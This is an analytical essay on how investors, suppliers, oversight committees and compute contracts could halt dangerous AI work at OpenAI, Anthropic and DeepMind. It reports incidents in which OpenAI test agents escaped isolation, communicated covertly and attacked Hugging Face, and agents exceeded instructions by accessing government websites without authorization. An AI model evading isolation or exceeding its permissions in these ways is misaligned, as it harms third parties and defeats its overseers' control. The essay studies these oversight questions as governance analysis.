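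Amazon used its right to buy the shares early, without waiting for either event. It paid $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30, according to *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* by 钛媒体, a Chinese technology news site. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, put Amazon's resulting stake at roughly 5 percent. The fullest account of the Financial Times story, 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, describes the two conditions as a listing and a major technical breakthrough, neither of which had happened. Amazon agreed to pay in full after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed Amazon to sell OpenAI cloud services more freely.

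On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least one other company. Amazon could still have waited to pay the last of the money until OpenAI met a condition, but it paid in the final week of July. Amazon may already have decided to pay, but the disclosure evidently did not persuade it to use its only leverage.

### What DeepMind's founders asked of Google

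Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. In this deal the sellers set the safety conditions. DeepMind's founders reportedly got Google to promise not to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes and to set up an ethics board. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders know its terms only from the founders' remarks and journalists' reports.

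The most detailed account is by Hal Hodson, who wrote in The Economist's magazine 1843 in 2019 that the companies had signed a separate "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which put the ethics board in control of any AGI that DeepMind built. This right would have been stronger than OpenAI's against Microsoft because it would have bound the laboratory's owner, not just a licensee. Like OpenAI's clause, though, it covered only AGI. Hodson relied on unnamed sources, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

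Google never published a list of the board's members. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Google set up a safety council after the purchase, and it met only once, at SpaceX. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks in which DeepMind sought a more independent legal structure. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

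The promise about military use also weakened over time. In August 2024 Time magazine reported that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organizations. Google's published AI principles had included a pledge since 2018 to stay out of weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, but Google deleted it in February 2025. That pledge was separate from the DeepMind deal, but Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind cofounder who had spoken publicly about the 2014 conditions, helped write the post announcing the change.

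The founders' bargaining power probably explains much of this. They could refuse to sell before the acquisition, but afterwards they worked for Google. Google also owned the laboratory that its promises were supposed to benefit, and a subsidiary could hardly sue its parent to enforce them. No outsider is known to have held a right to enforce the terms, and there is no public record of anyone using them to stop a project.

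### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

Besides Microsoft's approval, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring in October 2025. Both supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both officials agreed not to object in return for commitments, which are published in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

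The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the new for-profit company's directors, and the power to remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. In theory, this removes a board's most obvious reason to release a dangerous product.

The right to stop belongs to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The right therefore has no fixed trigger, such as AGI or a profit figure, that people could dispute. The committee is supposed to decide on grounds of danger.

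California also required OpenAI's nonprofit and its company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that outsiders therefore don't know what OpenAI counts as a safety or security matter, or what the committee can veto.

The committee had a similar power before the 2025 commitments. When OpenAI reorganized it in 2024, The Decoder reported that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release. The main gain from the commitments is that OpenAI now owes them to someone outside the company. A California court can hear disputes, and OpenAI needs the attorney general's written consent to end the memorandum, whereas it and Microsoft ended the AGI clause by themselves.

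However, the memorandum requires OpenAI to give California only "advance notice" of a material change to the committee's authority, with no minimum period and no express right for the attorney general to refuse. By comparison, OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before its nonprofit consents to a change of control or moves its headquarters out of the state. The attorney general could argue in court that weakening the committee breaks OpenAI's promise that the committee "will continue to have" its power to halt releases. OpenAI could answer that the notice clause would be pointless if that power could never change.

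Neither attorney general can order the committee to stop a particular model, but both can sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments. In an update that November, Not For Private Gain quoted Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### How the committee has used its power

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), he said the committee considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. Around the same time, he declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency.

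Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

This is better evidence of a working safety brake than anything in the history of the AGI clause, but it is still limited. In his published testimony, Kolter doesn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee, and the requests may have come before the 2025 commitments. The evidence does weaken an objection from Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the company. The absence of pushback could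 mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up very much.

The largest known stops of 2026 seem to have come from OpenAI's management and researchers:

- In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) thought might be the first public case of its kind.
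- In September, it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization.
- On September 28, it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as reported by Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

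Beaumont attributes the September 28 decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and doesn't mention the committee. Nothing public shows that the committee influenced the decision, though it may have been involved privately, and a company that knows a committee can block a release may be quicker to delay one itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The committee only partly addresses that objection, since its members are directors of OpenAI's nonprofit.

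A more basic limit is that a power to halt releases does not cover internal testing. In the attack that OpenAI disclosed in July, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them took part in attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the models internally at the time, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack.

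The committee's approval right might have applied more broadly. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. If the decision to resume counted as an action relating to safety and security, the committee could perhaps have refused to approve it. But the committee would have needed to know about the problem, and it isn't public whether anyone told it. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

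The committee may not have the means to look for such problems itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. When the group published its report in September, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and to the committee. Christiano attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so he appears to be the second independent director that OpenAI had promised to find within a year. His appointment gives the committee another member with technical knowledge and no duties to the company's stockholders, but no dedicated staff.

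### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's investors have even less formal power over safety than Amazon had over OpenAI. The company's S-1 divides its stock into five classes and separates voting power from the right to profit:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
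| F | A company owned by Anthropic's seven cofounders | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the cofounders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |

Public investors can vote on general matters, including electing the minority of directors the trust doesn't choose. But the cofounders' company always outvotes them if it votes the cofounders' single Class F share as a block. Partners that both supply and fund Anthropic, such as Amazon and Google, probably hold much of the non-voting Class N stock. If they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally becomes voting Class A stock.

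The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of this structure closest to a safety brake. Anthropic describes it as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and bring expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust can't vote to halt a model, but it can choose directors who would and remove those who wouldn't. A majority of the board could then tell management to stop. This might work against a management that was careless for years, but it would be a slow way to stop a release planned for next week.

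Anthropic's directors must also consider more than OpenAI's do. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust, but only if both groups agree. On that reading, founders who wanted to remove a cautious board would need the employees' support. This could be a real check if employees were worried about a model, but a weak one if they were keen to release it, and employees of technology companies usually own shares whose value depends on such releases. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, "not an AI safety body", and expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them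 have left.

The investors' weakness is deliberate. Anthropic presents the structure as part of its commitment to safety, and there is a good argument for that. People mostly buy shares to make money, and stockholders with a majority of the votes could replace a board that held back a profitable model. A cloud company with votes might also use them to win a better contract. Denying investors control makes it easier for Anthropic's leaders to stop work, even at a large cost, without losing their jobs. The rule that OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' interests on safety questions rests on the same idea.

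The argument is a convincing reason not to give investors a brake, and Amazon's payment to OpenAI, days after the disclosure of a serious incident, suggests they might not use one anyway. But the share structure protects the founders' reckless decisions as well as their careful ones. It also does not limit the pressure that partners can apply through contracts. Google does not need a vote to withhold funding that depends on Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic would still have to pay for computing power during any pause. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow the development of frontier models only if the rest of the industry does too.

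## SpaceX's right to take computing power back from Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic rented a large data center from SpaceX, whose AI division builds the rival Grok models. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said publicly that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Such a term would let a supplier stop AI work because of danger, without going to court. But neither company has published the contract, and the termination right that both describe in their securities filings does not depend on danger. After an initial period, either side can end the contract for any reason on 90 days' notice.

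### The Colossus agreements

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to train Grok, and later moved that training to a newer and larger site, Colossus II. On May 6 Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, a type of chip widely used for AI. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Later that month Anthropic extended the deal to Colossus II, Tech Monitor reported.

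Both companies had an obvious commercial reason for the deal. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Grok was bringing in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. Musk had more chips than Grok needed, and Anthropic had more users than it could serve. Colossus 1 may also have been hard for SpaceX to use itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers.

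SpaceX disclosed on May 20, in the S-1 for its share listing, that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. Bloomberg Law calculated the total at nearly $45 billion in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The original wording, which Willison (2026) quotes, let either side end the agreements on 90 days' notice and mentioned no minimum period.

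### When either side can leave

About a week later, Musk described the deal differently on X, calling it "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). On June 1, SpaceX filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added an initial three-month period before anyone could give notice.

The deal then grew. In September, Reuters saw an Anthropic filing that put the company's maximum payment at $84.5 billion, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic's public S-1 of October 26 raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compares the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

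| Account | Price | Notice possible from | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk on X, May 28 | Not stated | After 180 days, read literally | 90 days |
| SpaceX's amended S-1, June 1 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | After three months, so about August 2026 | 90 days |
| Anthropic's S-1, October 26 | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up to $120.5 billion in total | January 2027 on one agreement, March 2027 on the other | 90 days |

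Musk's account may be consistent with SpaceX's June filing. Three months followed by 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days, so he may have meant the shortest time the deal could last. Taken literally, he said the notice period would follow the 180 days, which makes about nine months in total. SpaceX could have ended a contract signed in early May by early November 2026 on the first reading, but not until late January 2027 on the second.

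The deal had changed by the time of the October figures. Anthropic wrote that it had made and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October, and that it expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out that the $120.5 billion is a maximum, and that the companies can reduce or cancel it under certain conditions.

The October terms kept the 90-day exit but delayed it. Neither company can give notice before January 2027, whereas the June terms would have let either do so from about August 2026. The monthly bill more than doubled over the same period. The delay probably made business sense for both companies, since Anthropic wanted a steady supply and SpaceX wanted steady income, but it weakened whatever value the exit had as a safety brake.

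The full contract remains private because SpaceX argued that it did not have to file the document. After SEC staff asked about this in May, SpaceX replied that its business did not substantially depend on the agreements. The company said it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models, and that either party could terminate "without adverse contractual consequences". If this is accurate, SpaceX would owe Anthropic no penalty for leaving, whatever its reason.

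### Whether "harm humanity" is in the contract

At the time of the May announcement, Musk wrote in a reply on X that SpaceX had kept a right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg noted that the press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

The later filings haven't settled the question. SpaceX's description of the agreements covers the price, the chips, the exit terms and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data, and the passage from Anthropic's S-1 that Cape Fear Advisors quotes covers much the same ground. Neither mentions harm. But both are short summaries that also leave out suspension and termination for breach, which a cloud contract would normally include, so the omission is only weak evidence that the agreements don't address harm.

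Anthropic's wording is slightly better evidence. It told investors that each agreement has an initial "non-cancelable" period. If SpaceX could reclaim the chips overnight during that period on its own judgment of harm, Anthropic could lose a large part of its computing power, and investors would want to know that. But lawyers often use "non-cancelable" only to rule out ending a contract without a reason, so the word doesn't exclude a special right for emergencies.

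Musk may have been paraphrasing an actual clause, or he may have had an ordinary acceptable use policy in mind. He may also have meant that SpaceX would use its general right to leave if Anthropic's AI did something terrible. This last explanation requires no hidden clause, because SpaceX can use that right for any reason. However, the right would not let SpaceX act during the initial periods, or act quickly after them.

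Even if the contract contains Musk's exact words, they would make a poor trigger for taking the computing power back. They refer to actions that harm humanity, which suggests that the harm must already have happened or at least begun. If testing showed that a model could help build a biological weapon, but it hadn't yet helped anyone, the right might not apply. It is also unclear whether the AI "engages in" an action when a person uses it to commit a crime, and "humanity" could mean everyone or just a large number of people.

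Musk did not say in his statement who would decide. Presumably SpaceX would, and Musk controls SpaceX. The company told investors in its June filing that he would be able to control the election of all its directors after the share sale.

SpaceX might also have trouble finding out that the trigger had occurred. It runs the buildings and chips, but Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data, and no public information indicates that SpaceX can see what the models are doing. SpaceX would probably learn of a danger from the news or from Anthropic.

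### A danger found in mid-January

Suppose SpaceX learns on January 15, 2027, that a model running at Colossus is helping people break into power grids, and gives notice the same day. Anthropic's S-1 gives only the months in which the initial periods end, so the exact dates are uncertain.

| | First agreement | Second agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial period ends | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| SpaceX can give notice | January 15, or by January 31 if the period is still running | Between March 1 and March 31 |
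| Anthropic loses the chips | Between April 15 and May 1 | Between May 30 and June 29 |
| Time since the danger was found | 90 to 106 days | 135 to 165 days |

These dates assume that SpaceX can't give notice until an initial period ends. The published wording might also allow notice during that period, as long as the agreement doesn't end until the period is over. In that case SpaceX could end both agreements on April 15, which would still leave Anthropic with the chips for three months.

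During those 90 days, Anthropic could go on using the chips as before. It could continue to offer the dangerous model, finish training its successor, or copy both to another provider's data center. It might even rush a training run to finish before the deadline. Anthropic would also keep paying SpaceX the full monthly rate, about $9.3 billion in total, even though SpaceX considered it a danger to the public.

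Three months' notice is long for an AI emergency. In the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, OpenAI's responders first linked suspicious activity to the company's tests on June 27, 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on July 21. A supplier that gave OpenAI 90 days' notice on June 27 would have had to keep its chips running until late September.

Losing the chips would hurt Anthropic, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the dangerous work. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic spent $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses on short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but SpaceX earned almost exactly that amount from its largest customer in the same quarter. Since short-term capacity costs much more per unit than the rest, SpaceX probably supplies well under half of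 Anthropic's computing power, even if it receives about half the money.

Anthropic could move the dangerous model to its remaining capacity and give its customers less computing power. When it first gained access to Colossus 1, it raised the usage limits for its coding tool and its Opus models, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. It could lower those limits again to protect its research. Most of the capacity that might replace Colossus arrives later, under long contracts that have their own problems.

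A right to suspend service immediately would work differently. SpaceX could cut off both sites on January 15, and any training run there would stop and lose its progress since the last saved copy. Anthropic could still run the model elsewhere, but it would have no time to prepare before it needed to find other computing power. If the alarm turned out to be false, SpaceX could restore service the next day, whereas after a termination it might already have promised the chips to somebody else.

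Immediate suspension would also do more harm to uninvolved people. SpaceX probably couldn't separate the dangerous model from the ordinary work running beside it, so it would have to shut down both, and people who use Claude in their jobs could lose service without warning. That disruption might well be justified by a real attack on power grids, but it would be a lot of harm to cause over a mistaken or dishonest accusation.

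### What SpaceX would gain or lose

SpaceX has a lot of money at stake. One customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, up from 19.5 percent in the second quarter. Anthropic will pay about $9.3 billion a quarter once SpaceX is delivering all the contracted computing power. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* that by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, while Musk sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine.

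A company in that position has a strong reason to overlook a danger, but how much it would lose by acting depends on the market for chips. When computing power is scarce, SpaceX could take it back from Anthropic and quickly find another customer, as it told the SEC it could. In a glut, the same decision could cost it billions. SpaceX's willingness to stop a dangerous model might therefore depend as much on the price of chips as on how dangerous the model is.

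SpaceX competes with Anthropic, which gives it the opposite incentive. Taking the chips back would weaken a rival and could free computing power for Grok. SpaceX told investors that the arrangement allowed it to reallocate the capacity to "our own internal initiatives if needed in the future". Musk gave the same reason for keeping the deal short. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote on X in May, adding that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". The Next Web reported that he also promised not to abandon Anthropic and to give it a reasonable transition out of the deal. A gradual exit would work much better in a commercial dispute than in an emergency.

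The 90-day exit also seems to be a standard SpaceX term. Google rents about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, and either side can leave that agreement on 90 days' notice after the end of 2026. According to SpaceX's third-quarter report, its cloud contracts typically last three years and can be ended on 90 days' notice. SpaceX is very unlikely to have designed this exit around the risks of Anthropic's AI, since it gives other customers the same one.

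Musk's comments in November were also mainly about business. After reports that Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX around mid-2027, he replied on X that SpaceX would be happy to take the computing power back, but thought the opposite might happen, according to 凤凰网. Less than two weeks later, he said Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). SpaceX had deployed only about 1.7 gigawatts in total by the end of September.

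Also in November, Musk mocked Anthropic's fears about AI and warned that the company could itself create the superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that it feared, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). If he meant the warning seriously, Anthropic was the kind of customer his statement in May was about, yet he was talking about renting it several times more computing power than SpaceX then had.

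### Why an outside supplier might be a good judge

There is still a reasonable argument for letting a supplier stop a laboratory's work for safety reasons. The people inside a laboratory may be the last to admit that their model has to be shut down, because they have spent months on it, the value of their shares may depend on it, and they may sincerely believe they can fix the problem while the model keeps running. OpenAI, for example, resumed the tests behind the Hugging Face attack even after its agents had crashed a server. A supplier with the same information and no stake in the results might have decided differently.

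A supplier also doesn't need the laboratory's cooperation. SpaceX could turn off the machines itself, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could act only through the board. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Fortune that whoever controls the data center "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now". A supplier's ability to turn off the machines would be especially useful if a laboratory lost control of its systems and couldn't be sure that its orders to stop would work.

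The threat alone might have some effect. A laboratory that could lose a data center after a serious incident would have a financial reason to prevent such incidents, and its supplier could ask for safety information before renting it more chips.

SpaceX's rivalry with Anthropic could help this right work as a safety brake. Most suppliers want their customers to grow, so they would probably wait too long to withdraw computing power. A competitor that would be glad to have its chips back is less likely to ignore evidence of a problem. Musk also worried about AI long before he rented out data centers. Moore remembered him as one of the loud voices calling it an existential threat to the human race, but added that Musk now predicts a world of abundance.

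### Why a competitor is a bad one

These arguments support giving the power to someone outside the laboratory, but they are much less convincing when that person is a competitor and the harm is undefined. In February 2026, three months before the deal, Musk called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" and accused it of hating Western civilization. After the deal, he said that nobody there had set off his "evil detector". Anthropic's models could hardly have changed that much in the meantime. If Musk's opinion of a company can change so quickly, a clause that depends on his view of what harms humanity gives it very little protection. Gene Munster, an investor who put the chance of the deal lasting two years at 80 percent, similarly told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision".

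SpaceX would be most tempted to abuse a harm clause when it had no other quick way out. After the initial periods, it can leave for any reason with 90 days' notice. But if it wanted the chips back in December 2026, or within a week, accusing Anthropic of harm could be the only way to get them. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported that Musk said in June the companies might renew the deal at a lower, equal or higher price. In talks over that price, SpaceX could gain a good deal of money by hinting at harm, without ever stopping anything.

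Such a clause could also make Anthropic less open about safety. Publishing its models' failures could give SpaceX grounds to take the computing power back. Anthropic might then report less or describe incidents in milder terms, and other laboratories and the public would learn less from them.

SpaceX has said that it would rent any reclaimed capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Reclaiming it would therefore slow Anthropic and speed up another laboratory, perhaps a less careful one, without reducing the total amount of AI work. That could still be useful if the danger came from one particular model, but it would do almost nothing about a danger that came from the general pace of AI development.

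A better clause could define the harm, for example as a serious attack carried out by a model or a loss of control over one. It could let SpaceX suspend service immediately but require an independent expert to confirm the danger within a few days, and forbid SpaceX to use or rent out the chips during the suspension. SpaceX would then have much less to gain from a false accusation. But it would also have less reason to act on a real danger, because it would lose about $100 million a day in rent unless the contract made Anthropic keep paying.

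## Computing commitments that a laboratory cannot cancel

A laboratory that thinks its own work has become dangerous can stop without waiting for a supplier or investor to act. No publicly known contract obliges Anthropic to train models, so it could halt all its training tomorrow, but it would have to keep paying for most of the computers. As of November 10, 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend about $900.9 billion by 2045, mostly on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

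### How a minimum-spend contract works

Many cloud customers pay only for what they use, but a customer with a minimum-spend contract promises to spend at least a set amount over a given period. If it spends less, it pays the supplier the difference, known as a true-up. Suppose a laboratory promises to spend $10 billion in a year, then stops training and uses only $7 billion of computing. It still owes the other $3 billion, so stopping saves it no money.

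The cost of a pause depends heavily on how often the supplier checks for a shortfall in spending. If it applies a minimum every year, three idle months could easily lead to a true-up payment. If it checks only the total at the end of a ten-year contract, the laboratory could use less now and more later, and owe nothing extra. Published accounts of Anthropic's contracts do not show how often its suppliers check.

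Suppliers want these promises partly because they borrow to buy chips and build data centers, and lenders are more willing to finance a data center if a customer has already agreed to pay for it. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that some of its providers depend on outside financing. A contract that the customer could leave whenever it became worried about its own models would be poor security for a long loan.

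Anthropic's S-1 describes minimum-spend contracts with the three largest American cloud providers. The table combines the accounts in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Minimum spend | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google commits a material breach and doesn't repair it |
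| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't repair it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Microsoft commits a material breach and doesn't repair it; Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

Anthropic owes these minimums "regardless of actual usage". If it discovered that its own model was dangerous, it would still be bound by all three contracts, because a supplier meets its obligations by delivering working computers on time.

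If Anthropic wanted to slow down while Microsoft was late in delivering capacity, the exception for undelivered capacity might let it cancel the late blocks. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. But Anthropic couldn't plan a pause around a supplier's delays.

### What the $900 billion includes

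Anthropic left the total blank in the S-1 it published on October 26, gave a figure of $895.4 billion in an amendment on November 2, and raised it by $5.5 billion eight days later. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) notes that about half of the later total is for leases that Anthropic had signed but that hadn't started by September 30. Zinner reports that the total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for computing on Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031, because the amount depends on delivery, pricing and other conditions.

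Anthropic may not have to pay all of the money. In the November 2 amendment, it wrote that about $213.8 billion was "subject to either exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement". Anthropic could not cancel all of this amount if it wanted to pause, because some of it depends on conditions such as whether a supplier can obtain financing, buildings or permits. For example, Cape Fear Advisors reports that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud provider, ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic could not use that condition to withdraw because of its own fears about a model.

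Anthropic didn't separate the contracts it could end itself from those that might fall through, so the amount it could choose to cancel is probably well below $213.8 billion. Cancelling would also reduce its near-term payments very little. Of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expected to pay in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, only about $4.3 billion, or 6 percent, was conditional or terminable.

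In the same amendment, Anthropic told investors that it might soon need stricter safety measures. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling severe risks, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently" meet that threshold (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its reasons to slow down and its computing bills are therefore likely to grow at the same time.

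### What is public about OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI may be just as tightly bound, but outsiders can't tell. As of mid-November, it had not published a securities filing, so the public information comes from its suppliers' filings and from announcements. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI's computing, including about $300 billion with the cloud company Oracle and the $250 billion that OpenAI promised Microsoft during its restructuring. No public document discloses whether OpenAI can cancel the contracts that make up $688 billion of the total. It can partly cancel the remaining $42.4 billion in contracts with the cloud provider CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras.

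By the same count, Anthropic has $441.7 billion in contracts marked non-cancelable, and no other buyer has any. The difference probably reflects how much Anthropic had to disclose before selling shares, and is weak evidence that OpenAI negotiated better terms. Oracle and Microsoft have the same reasons to want a firm promise from OpenAI as Anthropic's suppliers have to want one from Anthropic. An S-1 from OpenAI would probably reveal much more, though OpenAI could still redact the details.

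### A 90-day pause in training

Suppose Anthropic stops training new models for 90 days but continues to sell its existing ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period of up to 90 days for laboratories whose models help build their successors.

If Anthropic paid the $69.8 billion at an even rate, about $17.2 billion would fall due during the pause. Conditional and terminable arrangements would make up only about $1.1 billion of that. Even the SpaceX agreements, which are unusually easy to leave, require 90 days' notice, so Anthropic would save nothing on them before the pause ended.

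Some of the $17.2 billion pays for serving customers, which would continue. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Those figures add up to $12.1 billion, but Zinner puts all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at 55 percent of its revenue, or about $9.0 billion, so the $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay and other research costs. If the whole $2.4 billion went on compute, about $6.6 billion of the $9.0 billion, or 73 percent, was left for research and other uses.

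| | Over 90 days |
|---|---|
| All payments due, at an even rate | $17.2 billion |
| Conditional or terminable part | $1.1 billion |
| Part that would normally pay for research, at 73 percent | About $12.6 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate | About $16.6 billion |

Anthropic would owe the $12.6 billion whether it trained or not, so the sum isn't an additional cost of pausing. It is roughly what Anthropic could save by pausing if its suppliers charged only for use. Both Anthropic and a laboratory with flexible contracts would lose time during a pause, but only the laboratory with flexible contracts would cut its largest expense.

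The even rate is a simplification because suppliers generally collect the money as they deliver the capacity. A pause in late 2026 would probably cost less than the table shows, and a pause a year later would cost more. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the first twelve months. The rest averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027, or $29 billion for every 90 days.

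Anthropic could afford one pause of this length. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold any shares to the public, according to Sean. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion before costs. Existing stockholders probably received a small part of this, because they had planned to sell about 3 percent of the shares on offer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Together, these funds would pay the first year's computing bills about three times over, even if Anthropic had no revenue.

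### Using the chips for something else

Anthropic could also reduce the cost by using idle training chips to serve customers. With less research to run, it could probably raise customers' usage limits and buy less of the expensive short-term computing it uses when demand exceeds its long-term supply.

But Anthropic would have far more spare capacity than it could easily sell. On the first-half figures, moving all the research compute to customers would nearly quadruple the compute available to them. To earn back $12.6 billion in 90 days, Anthropic would have to raise its revenue about 75 percent above the third-quarter rate. Revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters, when the company was also releasing new models, so a 75 percent rise would be hard to achieve with old ones. Anthropic would more likely recover only part of the money, perhaps by cutting prices to attract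 more use.

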